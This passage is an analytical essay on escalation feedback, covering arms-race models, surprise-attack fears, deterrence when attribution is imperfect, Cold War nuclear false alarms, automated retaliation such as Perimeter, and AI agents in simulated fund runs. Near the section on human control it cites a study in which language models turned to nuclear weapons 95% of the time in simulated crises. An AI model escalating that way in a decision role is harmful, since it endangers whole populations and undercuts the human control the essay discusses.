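Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. The terms u and v stand for grievances or ambitions that make a country arm regardless of what the other does.

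Setting both rates to zero gives the levels at which the race could stop. For the first country it is

x = (bu + kv)/(ab − kl).

The race settles there only if ab exceeds kl, so restraint must outweigh reaction. Dividing by ab gives (k/a) × (l/b) < 1, the familiar condition that the product of the two sides' responses must be below 1.

In the following example, both countries start without arms, and u and v are both 10. In the stable case, the reactions k and l are both 1 and the restraints a and b are both 2, so kl is 1 and ab is 4. In the unstable case, the reactions are 2 and the restraints are 1, so kl is 4 and ab is 1.

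| Year | Each country's arms, stable case | Each country's arms, unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 190.9 |
| Long run | 10 | No limit |

If neither country in the stable case reacted to the other, each would settle at 5. When they do react, each extra unit of one country's arms makes the other want k/a = 0.5 units more, so by the total-response formula each settles at 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10. Grievances change this level but don't affect whether the race is stable.

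In the unstable case, goodwill can lead to disarmament if both countries start low enough. If u and v are −10, two countries that both start below 10 will disarm, while two that both start above 10 will arm without limit.

Richardson described his equations as what people would do if they did not stop to think. That assumption describes automated responders fairly well, though it seriously limits the equations as a theory of governments.

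### Schelling on the fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling asked whether people who do stop to think can fall into the same spiral. His RAND Corporation paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other will shoot first out of fear. Schelling wanted to know whether these fears multiply.

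In his first model, they do not. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a war that both start 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5 and suffering one −0.5. Each side has a known probability P of attacking when it would do better to wait, whether through irrationality or by accident. A side that waits can expect (1 − P) − 0.5P, while one that attacks can expect 0.5(1 − P), so waiting is better as long as P is below 0.5.

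If P is 0.2 on both sides, neither has a reason to attack, and each can see that the other has none. Further reasoning about what the other side expects does not change either side's decision. If one side's P rises above 0.5, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side attacks too because it expects this. Either both sides attack or neither does, with no gradual build-up of danger.

Fear multiplies when it makes each side more likely to attack. A nervous householder is more likely to fire, which makes the burglar more nervous and more likely to attack in turn. Schelling found a version of this feedback that does not depend on nerves, in warning systems that can err both ways. A system may miss a real attack, or it may mistake seagulls for bombers and trigger retaliation for an attack that never happened. For a given design, requiring less evidence of an attack reduces missed attacks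 but increases false alarms.

A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly require less evidence before retaliating. This makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm, so the other side has more to fear and requires less evidence too. Schelling showed that the process settles if the product of the two sides' responses is below 1.

For example, suppose each side raises its probability of a mistaken attack by 0.5 percentage points for every 1-point rise in the other's. A fault that adds 1 point to A's probability adds 0.5 to B's, then another 0.25 to A's, and so on. The product is 0.25, and A's probability ends up 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 points higher. If each side instead responds with 1.2 points, the product is 1.44 and the probabilities climb until a deliberate attack is better than waiting, as in the first model. (One effect works the other way. If the opponent's warning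 system becomes more reliable, an accidental attack on it is less likely to succeed, which is a reason for more caution.)

Even when the process settles, both sides are worse off than if neither had lowered its standard. Schelling concluded that if two sides had equal chances of deliberate attack and had to agree on identical warning systems, they would do best to have none. One side's gain from avoiding surprise is the other's loss from failing to achieve it, so those effects cancel, while false alarms harm both. The conclusion assumes that surprise attack is less attractive than peace even without warning systems.

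Schelling recognized that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither side can observe how much evidence the other will require in a crisis. He suggested that the two sides could instead make their own forces less capable of surprise attack, or improve the opponent's warning system, even at their own expense. But he warned that a technically better system is not always safer. If an improvement means that extra reliability brings a larger increase in false alarms, the two sides could end up with more false alarms overall.

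Schelling's first model assumes that each side knows the other's P. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, show that fear can spread much further when motives are private. Each leader has a personal cost of aggression, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and m. A leader who attacks a peaceful opponent gains μ, and one who stays peaceful when the other attacks loses d, which is larger than μ. Leaders whose cost is below μ attack regardless of what they expect the opponent to do. Those with slightly higher costs attack because the opponent might be in the first group, which gives leaders with even higher costs a reason to attack.

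When m is greater than d, the chain stops, and leaders attack only if their cost is below

μ/(1 − (d − μ)/m).

This is the earlier formula for the total response, with a gain of (d − μ)/m. If μ is 1, d is 8 and m is 10, 10% of leaders want war for its own sake, but 33% attack. If d rises above 10, everybody attacks, although 90% of leaders would prefer peace if they could be sure the other side would not attack.

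Baliga and Sjöström also find that if very few leaders want war for its own sake, exchanging messages beforehand can make peace almost certain, even with no penalty for lying. Moderately tough leaders have an incentive to identify themselves, because they want to know what the opponent will do. Once they do, fear of the few real aggressors no longer spreads through them to the peaceful majority. A responder that reads only radar or network traffic cannot use such messages to tell a frightened opponent from an aggressive one.

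### Historians' objections

Historians mainly object that Schelling's account of how wars start does not match the record. Gavin argues that Schelling and his colleagues relied on a simplified story about July 1914, in which each army's mobilization forced the next until Europe was at war. Baliga and Sjöström repeat a version of this story, citing Henry Kissinger's description of the pre-war military plans as a doomsday machine. According to Gavin, most historians now attribute the war to deliberate political decisions, not to mobilization schedules alone.

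Gavin makes a similar point about Pearl Harbor, the model for Cold War fears of a "bolt from the blue". The time and place of the attack surprised the United States, but both governments understood that American demands on Japan had made war very likely. Gavin finds little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or unintended escalation, driven mainly by military considerations, have been the primary causes of modern wars. He cites a study of American wars against Native Americans as a contrasting view.

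The criticism is strong against the claim that past wars began as runaway exchanges, but it is weaker as a prediction about automated retaliation, because the governments in these cases had days or months to reconsider. The nuclear age has also had few severe crises between major powers, and even a system with a gain of 1 will usually survive a few disturbances.

Gavin also sees a contradiction in Schelling's advice, which addressed how to prevent unwanted war while recommending that governments exploit the risk of it. In a July 1961 memo for President Kennedy on the Berlin crisis, Schelling proposed that nuclear weapons, if used, should serve to frighten the Soviet leadership rather than to win the battle. Nitze raised his sequence of three, six and twelve as an objection to this plan. The first model gives some support to the objection, because such a threat works by raising the opponent's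 estimate of P, and a high enough estimate also makes striking first worthwhile.

### When the attacker may be someone else

The models so far have only two sides, so each knows whom to blame. The victim of a cyberattack often doesn't know who attacked. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into American military computers. American investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to originate.

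*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three errors. A false alarm is a perceived attack that did not happen, a detection failure is a real attack that the defender misses, and misidentification is blaming the wrong attacker. In the paper's model, a defender faces several possible attackers and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one, so it retaliates when it is confident enough of a suspect's guilt. Each attacker weighs the benefit of attacking against the extra risk of retaliation.

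Attribution errors link attackers to each other even if they have no other connection. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation for their own attacks, so they attack more too. In 2018, according to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to attack the Winter Olympics. North Korea was a convenient suspect because of its earlier attacks.

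Better detection can make this worse. In a worked example from Baliga and colleagues, a defender retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. There are two suspects, North and South. North has an opportunity to attack in a third of all periods, South in another third, and neither in the remaining third. North initially uses 80% of its opportunities, and South uses 50%. The table shows what the defender's sensors report after an attack.

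| Attack | Nothing | Evidence pointing to North | Evidence pointing to South |
|---|---|---|---|
| By South | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| By North, old sensors | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| By North, new sensors | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the old sensors, evidence pointing to North is correct 76% of the time and evidence pointing to South is always correct, so the defender retaliates in both cases. The new sensors detect every attack by North, but a third of those attacks now look like South's work. Deterrence then collapses in stages:

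1. Evidence pointing to South is now correct only 38% of the time, so the defender stops acting on it.
2. South no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity.
3. With South attacking more, evidence pointing to North is correct only 62% of the time, so the defender stops acting on that too.
4. North also attacks at every opportunity.

Attacks rise from 43% of periods to 67%, although neither suspect has become any more hostile.

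More precise evidence can also backfire when there is only one suspect. Suppose investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, and can find it after a quarter of the attacks. When they don't find it, the other evidence is less convincing than before, so the defender is less likely to retaliate. In the numerical example, the probability of an attack rises from 25% to 33%.

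Some improvements always help, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose origin is clear. Missing an attack is better than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party. The examples assume that attackers know how good the defender's sensors are, so a secret improvement would not have these harmful effects.

A defender can do better by committing to a rule in advance, but the optimal rule does not call for harsher retaliation after every kind of evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018) explain that when deterrence makes real attacks rarer, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm or to point to the wrong suspect, so the defender may need to hold back. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three authors, recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin is clear and holding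 back when it is not. They would also direct extra threats at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive.

In the example with the code, the attacker gains 1/3 from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates. Before the discovery, ambiguous evidence appears after 75% of attacks and in 25% of periods without one. If the defender commits to retaliating two-thirds of the time when this evidence appears, an attack raises the risk of retaliation by (0.75 − 0.25) × 2/3 = 1/3, which cancels the attacker's gain. A retaliation rate slightly above two-thirds prevents attacks.

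After the discovery, the code appears in a quarter of attacks, and ambiguous evidence alone appears in half. The discovery weakened deterrence when the defender could not commit to a response. A defender that can commit to retaliating whenever it finds the code can maintain deterrence while retaliating on ambiguous evidence only slightly more than a third of the time. Mistaken retaliation then falls from about one period in six to one in twelve.

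Automating retaliation can make a commitment to retaliate believable. But if the rule prevents every attack, any remaining retaliation is a response to a false alarm. The model of Baliga and colleagues ends with that retaliation, so the target cannot strike back. If the target has its own retaliation rule and the gain between the two is 0.8, the total damage is five times that of the initial mistaken strike. The best rule against a suspect that cannot respond may therefore be far too harsh against one that can.

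## Nuclear warning systems and automated retaliation

A threat to retaliate is credible only if the state could still retaliate after an attack. Nuclear missiles put that ability in doubt because they can travel between continents in about half an hour, and the first to land could kill the leaders who would order the reply. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built networks of satellites, radars and computers to detect an attack within minutes. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order if its leaders were dead.

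Nuclear warning networks sometimes reported attacks that were not happening, but nobody launched a missile in response. Automatic retaliation would preserve some of the reasons nobody launched and remove others.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before any weapon explodes. It lets a state use missiles that the attack would destroy, but it relies on sensor data alone. A state can instead wait for the first explosions and launch while the attack is still under way, or absorb the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Waiting gives the state better evidence that the attack is real but leaves it with fewer missiles.

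The fewer missiles a state needs for retaliation, the less it gains by launching early. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites a Soviet document in which planners expected only about 15% of mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that considers 80 targets enough has little reason to launch early. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that states that doubt they could retaliate without risky automation are the most likely to accept it.

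Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Without radars close to the American launch sites, leaders would have had too little time to decide, and American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy the Soviet force in its silos. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving towards launching during an attack, though still after the first explosions. Russia's published doctrine has gone further since 2020, allowing nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. In 2024 Russia extended this condition to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks that the underlying procedures have probably changed little, and that Moscow may have chosen the wording to make attackers less certain of its response.

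The United States had more time to decide. Its satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from Soviet territory, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), although missiles from a nearby submarine might leave only a few minutes. In the late 1970s, American war plans began to include launching under attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later an analyst of nuclear command, thought this weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm an attack was really happening.

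The Carnegie Endowment has described the United States and Russia as the only states able to respond before incoming weapons explode. China may be joining them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a December 2025 Pentagon assessment that Chinese radars and satellites are meant to make such a response possible.

### What Perimeter did and what people did

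Perimeter is often called "Dead Hand" and described as a machine that would have destroyed the United States by itself. Podvig's account of the Soviet launch procedure leaves more to people:

1. The early-warning system reports an attack, and the General Staff contacts the political and military leaders.
2. The leaders may issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the weapons physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command connects the channels that would carry one.
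3. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders can then order a launch or decide against it.
4. If the explosions are confirmed but the leaders and the central command post are lost, a reserve command post may issue the order instead.
5. Perimeter launches command missiles, which transmit the order directly to the silos.

According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter's sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. If they detected a nuclear explosion and the link to the leadership was dead, the system transferred launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. These steps were automatic, but the officers still had to decide whether to launch, so on this account Perimeter was not a fully automated responder.

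Requiring several conditions at once protects strongly against error if the conditions fail independently. If three conditions each appeared falsely on one occasion in 100, all three would appear falsely together on one occasion in a million. But a single event could produce more than one of them. A large earthquake near Moscow, for example, might trigger the seismic sensors and cut the communication lines, though it would not produce radiation. The preliminary command was a further safeguard, because the reserve post had no authority without it.

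The evidence is uneven. Podvig relies largely on memoirs, interviews and a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer. The existence of the command missiles is well established. Podvig also cites Soviet documents from the 1980s about a fully automatic mode, which leaders would have switched on in a crisis after warning the adversary. The same documents indicate that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way. It is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had, or what condition the system is in now.

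### The case for automatic retaliation

Automatic retaliation removes much of the gain from killing an opponent's leaders in a first strike. Suppose an attacker believes that a strike on the leadership has a 60% chance of preventing any reply. If the target adds an automatic backup that works 90% of the time, the chance of escaping retaliation falls to 6%. A leader who trusts such a backup also has less need to launch on warning, and can wait to see whether an alarm is real.

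The other argument is that automating the launch decision makes a nuclear threat harder to dismiss. A leader who has threatened nuclear war over a limited issue may prefer to back down when the moment comes, because the opponent would retaliate. The opponent knows this and may ignore the threat. A computer set to launch under fixed conditions would do so regardless of the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz compare handing over the decision to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

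Neither benefit exists unless the opponent knows about the system. The plan for a fully automatic Soviet mode included a warning to the adversary for this reason, but Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States. A secret backup can still make its owner calmer, but it cannot deter anyone. Proof is also difficult. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that a state would not share the program's source code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and would be tempted to bluff.

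### Experiments with the British public and members of parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other Russian AI systems launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect the NATO action. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the arrangement.

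The researchers ran three experiments and registered their predictions in advance. In the two public samples, each person read one version, while the members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the other one.

| Sample | Expected chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for military action despite the threat | Expected risk of a nuclear accident |
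|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% of people strongly opposed military action under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% under the other threat. The description of the automated threat included a sentence emphasizing that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The second experiment dropped that sentence, and the automated threat's effect on support for military action could no longer be distinguished from zero.

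The MPs' answers are harder to interpret because the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not think Russia more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or that backing down from a machine would be easier to justify to voters. Either explanation is possible, but the theory was that automation works by making threats more believable, and the sample closest to real decision-makers did not show this effect. The MPs also read both versions side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the automation.

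The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that automation can add some pressure in a crisis in which a state uses nuclear threats to protect a conquest. They do not test a system like Perimeter, which would have responded to a nuclear attack. Participants were also told that the automated system had really been switched on, which removes the hardest practical problem, convincing an adversary that it is on. Even with that assurance, 42% to 47% of the first public sample supported military action.

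### How reliable an automatic system would have to be

A state considering automated retaliation has to weigh any benefit against the chance of a mistaken launch. Suppose the state faces a 0.2% chance of deliberate nuclear attack each year, and automated retaliation would halve it. If a mistaken launch is about as bad as an attack, the system is worth having only if its chance of launching by mistake is below 0.1% a year, or less than once in 1,000 years on average.

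No operating record could demonstrate that a nuclear warning or retaliation system fails rarely enough. If a system runs for n years without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its annual failure rate is below about 3/n. After 40 years without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 7.5% a year, and ruling out a rate of one failure per 1,000 years would take about 3,000 failure-free years. Soviet designers reportedly wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic asteroid impact. They could support such a figure only by analysing the design, which would cover only the faults that someone had thought of.

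### November 1979

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, collects data from warning sensors and sends its assessments to other headquarters. On 9 November 1979 its computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack, and the same information appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews also went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The alert ended after six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm any launches.

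Engineers had been testing software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow entered the live warning display. The National Security Archive disputes the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of money. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander reported that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

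### June 1980

Seven months later, on the night of 3 June 1980, a failing chip worth 46 cents caused a false alarm. NORAD continuously sent messages giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, partly to check that the lines were working. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs that night from declassified records, but some of the times are approximate because the records conflict in places.

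| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | Its duty officer orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
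| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a first-level conference of the command centres |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 02:51 | The Pacific airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |

The displays contradicted one another, and officers could see that the satellites and radars were detecting nothing. A Senate report found that every command post was convinced the data were wrong before the duty officer escalated the conference, and it explained the escalation as a way to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes that this explanation is too generous and that staff followed their checklists when their own information should have ended the alert much sooner.

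On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers appeared again. Bomber crews started their engines a second time, although everybody now knew the system was producing errors. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a threat assessment conference on that day too, but this is apparently a mistake, according to the later reconstruction.

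One famous story of a false alarm may date from 1979 or 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that a military aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call President Carter, the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* links them to the false alarm of 3 June 1980, which is a closer match in hour and numbers.

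### September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service the previous December reported one American missile launch, and a few minutes later several more. The computer classed this as a missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite command centre, checked the equipment and found no fault, but the satellite's visual image showed no launches. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

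According to Podvig, the computer apparently sent the alarm up the whole chain to the General Staff automatically, and Petrov's assessment followed it. The Arms Control Association gives the more familiar version, in which Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering action, and believes it would probably have recognized the error anyway. At most, the General Staff could have set the preliminary command in motion, and it would then have waited for explosions that never came. Petrov's judgement was correct and useful, but the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration.

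Other Soviet false alarms ended similarly. In January 1978, a commander demonstrating a radar site to a visiting official ran training data showing a Chinese attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A higher command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognized the mistake and did nothing.

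### Whether a machine would have done better

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people checked the alarm against information that had not passed through the faulty part. An automated system could do the same. The American military already requires two different kinds of source, such as satellites and radar, to confirm an attack before a retaliatory launch. An automated system applying that rule to the raw sensor data would have rejected all three alarms, and on 3 June 1980 it might have done so sooner than the officers did. But the rule protects against a fault only if the two sources remain independent. In November 1979 and June 1980, the error arose in the computers that processed and distributed the warnings, so a system that read their output would have received false data.

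People also used knowledge that did not come from sensors. Petrov doubted that the United States would attack without a prolonged crisis, or begin with so few missiles, and he knew that the satellites were new and unreliable. Such reasoning depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm a year (8,760 hours). If the chance of an attack in a given hour is one in 10 million, an alarm is genuine less than 0.1% of the time. If a severe crisis raises that chance to one in 10,000, the same alarm is genuine about 47% of the time. The calm reactions of 1979 to 1983 are therefore weak evidence about how officers would behave when they already expected war.

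Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear*, describe an American rule under which, in a crisis, one type of sensor was enough for a high-confidence warning. The loss of a sensor to presumed enemy action also counted as a sign of attack. The threshold for a warning therefore fell when each side had most reason to fear that the other would act by mistake, which is how fear multiplies in Schelling's model of warning systems.

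### Whether alerts feed each other

A false alarm on one side could also lead each side to react to the other. In the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's account, one side raises its readiness while it checks the alarm, the other detects this and raises its own, and the first takes that response as confirmation that the alarm was real. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that warning systems had linked the two arsenals so closely that alerts could build on each other, as the mobilizations of 1914 had done. When journalists asked in 1980 whether such a "chain reaction" was possible, an American defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

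October 1973 provides a test, because one side's alert was real and obvious. Near the end of that month's Arab–Israeli war, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that his country might act alone in sending forces to Egypt. On the night of 24 to 25 October, the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world. The Soviet Union did not respond with a comparable nuclear alert, and the crisis soon eased. The feedback gain was low, since a large American action produced almost no Soviet reaction of the kind Bracken feared.

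The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support the same conclusion, though less clearly. American aircraft took off, but the only known Soviet reaction in 1979 was a letter from Brezhnev five days later, calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Soviet leadership may have learned of the incident from newspapers, so it is uncertain whether Soviet sensors had detected anything to react to.

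None of these cases involved an unexplained alarm when both sides had already prepared their forces for war. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these accidents, argued that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such tests could themselves cause alarm. According to GAO, a Soviet submarine exercise on 15 March 1980 included a missile that initially seemed to be heading for the United States, which led to a threat assessment conference. This was only 80 days before the false alarm of 3 June.

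The mathematician Linn Sennott was concerned with overlapping false alarms, in which a second arrives before anybody has resolved the first. A simple calculation shows why the risk can rise quickly. If N alarms occur at random each year and each takes a fraction t of a year to resolve, the expected number of overlaps is

N × Nt = N²t.

In 1979 and 1980, fewer than 100 events a year looked like possible threats to North America. If 100 such events occurred in a year and each took five minutes to resolve, two would overlap about once every ten years. If a crisis doubled both the rate of alarms and the time needed to resolve each one, overlaps would be eight times as frequent. Alarms with a common cause would overlap even more often.

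Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data in *Accidental Nuclear War* to estimate that, under launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. At that rate, the chance of at least one such alarm over two lengthy crises would be 75%. The estimate depends on how many of the recorded alarms, none of which led to a launch in peacetime, would have done so in a crisis.

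*The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* argues instead that no false alarm posed a large danger of accidental war. This is persuasive for the known Soviet cases, since Soviet procedure was normally to wait for explosions before retaliating. It is less reassuring about a state that actually intends to launch on warning, because that state would not have the delay that made the Soviet alarms fairly harmless.

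### Pre-emptive wars and the mobilizations of 1914

Dan Reiter argued in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), which Horowitz and colleagues cite, that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. He found only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. This rarity suggests that fear of being attacked does not often drive states to strike first. Leaders who feared an attack usually had strong political reasons not to start the war themselves.

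The First World War is the most important of these for anyone worried about automatic escalation. In the traditional account, which Gavin criticizes, Russia's mobilization forced Germany to mobilize too, and the German plan began with an immediate attack through Belgium. Marc Trachtenberg disputed this in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), arguing that Russian leaders had not lost control of events, because they knew when they ordered general mobilization that it would very probably mean war.

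The sequence of orders supports him on this point. On 29 July the Tsar cancelled general mobilization after a telegram from the German Kaiser, then ordered it again the next day. The process was not automatic, since one man could stop it overnight. German planning fits the traditional account better, because people decided whether to begin but the plan largely determined what would follow. On 1 August the Kaiser wanted to send the army east instead of west, and his chief of staff replied that nobody could improvise such a change.

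In these cases, people held back because they considered the political consequences of striking first or changed their minds overnight. A rule that triggers a launch when its conditions are met includes no step for weighing those consequences or reconsidering.

### Commitments to human control

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described this understanding as informal. They proposed a binding agreement among more nuclear powers that each would also write into its own law, but conceded that compliance might be impossible to verify.

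An American defence act passed in December 2024 states as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022, by contrast, calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. It is not known whether a machine exists to carry out this strike or whether officers would do so on orders given in advance.

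Concern about AI gives such commitments more urgency. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) cites simulated crises in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. However, a commitment about the final decision does not cover the computers people use to judge whether an attack is under way. On 3 June 1980, officers could dismiss the numbers on their screens because they had direct access to the sensors and the errors were crude. If an AI system combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, officers might have no separate information to check it against, and even NORAD's staff might be unable to explain how the system reached it.

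## Experiments with AI models as traders, investors and crisis leaders

A relay or a stop-loss order does the same thing whenever a reading or price crosses its threshold. An AI system may learn from experience when to act, or reason about each situation, so nobody sets its threshold directly. Such a system could make cascades rarer if it buys when it recognizes that a price is falling only because of mechanical selling. It could also make them worse if thousands of copies of one model reach the same conclusion at once. In 2026 researchers tested such systems in simulated funds, markets and nuclear crises.

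### A fund that pays less when others leave

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, studies a mutual fund that can sell its assets quickly only at a loss. The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 20 of them always stay. The other 30 are AI agents, which choose at the same time whether to redeem their shares for 1 each or wait for the fund's investments to mature.

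The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay each agent that redeems, and the loss falls on the investors who stay. If W agents redeem, each investor who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the investments are doing. With θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 agents redeem and only 0.79 if 29 do. An agent should therefore redeem if it expects more than 20 others to redeem. Both extremes are stable, like calm and riot in Granovetter's crowd. If everybody stays, nobody gains by leaving, and if all 30 agents leave, none of them would have gained by staying. This is true for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above it staying is better.

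The first experiment used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error that is already common in algorithmic trading. The agents do not know the payoff formula. For each level of θ, an agent keeps one estimate of what redeeming pays and another of what staying pays. It normally chooses the action with the higher estimate but sometimes chooses at random, to gather experience. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

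new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff.

Training lasted 500,000 rounds, during which the chance that an agent chose at random fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. By the end, all 30 agents redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. The agents had learned the same threshold by trial and error, so a small change in θ near that point could make them all redeem at once.

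The researchers then made staying riskier without changing its average payoff. The fund now earned its full return with probability θ and otherwise defaulted, leaving those who stayed with nothing. An investor who cares only about the average payoff would behave as before, but the Q-learning agents kept redeeming at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying pays more on average whatever the others do.

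A run of defaults can lead an agent to redeem even when staying pays more on average. At θ = 0.8, if everybody stays, the payoff is 2 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.6. If an agent has learned this average and then meets five defaults in a row, its estimate drops to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and finally 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so the agent now redeems, and it can discover that staying is better only through a rare random choice. The probability of five defaults in a row is only about one in 3,000, but the training is long enough for such runs to occur.

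A default affects every agent that stayed, so their estimates fall together. The withdrawals therefore start with a common shock, and each one then lowers the payoff for the agents that remain. When investors could recover 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, again with the same average payoff, the agents no longer redeemed in conditions where staying was always better. Slower learning delayed the withdrawals but did not prevent them.

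### Thirty copies that disagreed

The second experiment replaced the Q-learning agents with 30 separate requests to DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each request described the payoffs and asked for one decision. Default risk made almost no difference to the decisions, because the model compared average payoffs in its reasoning.

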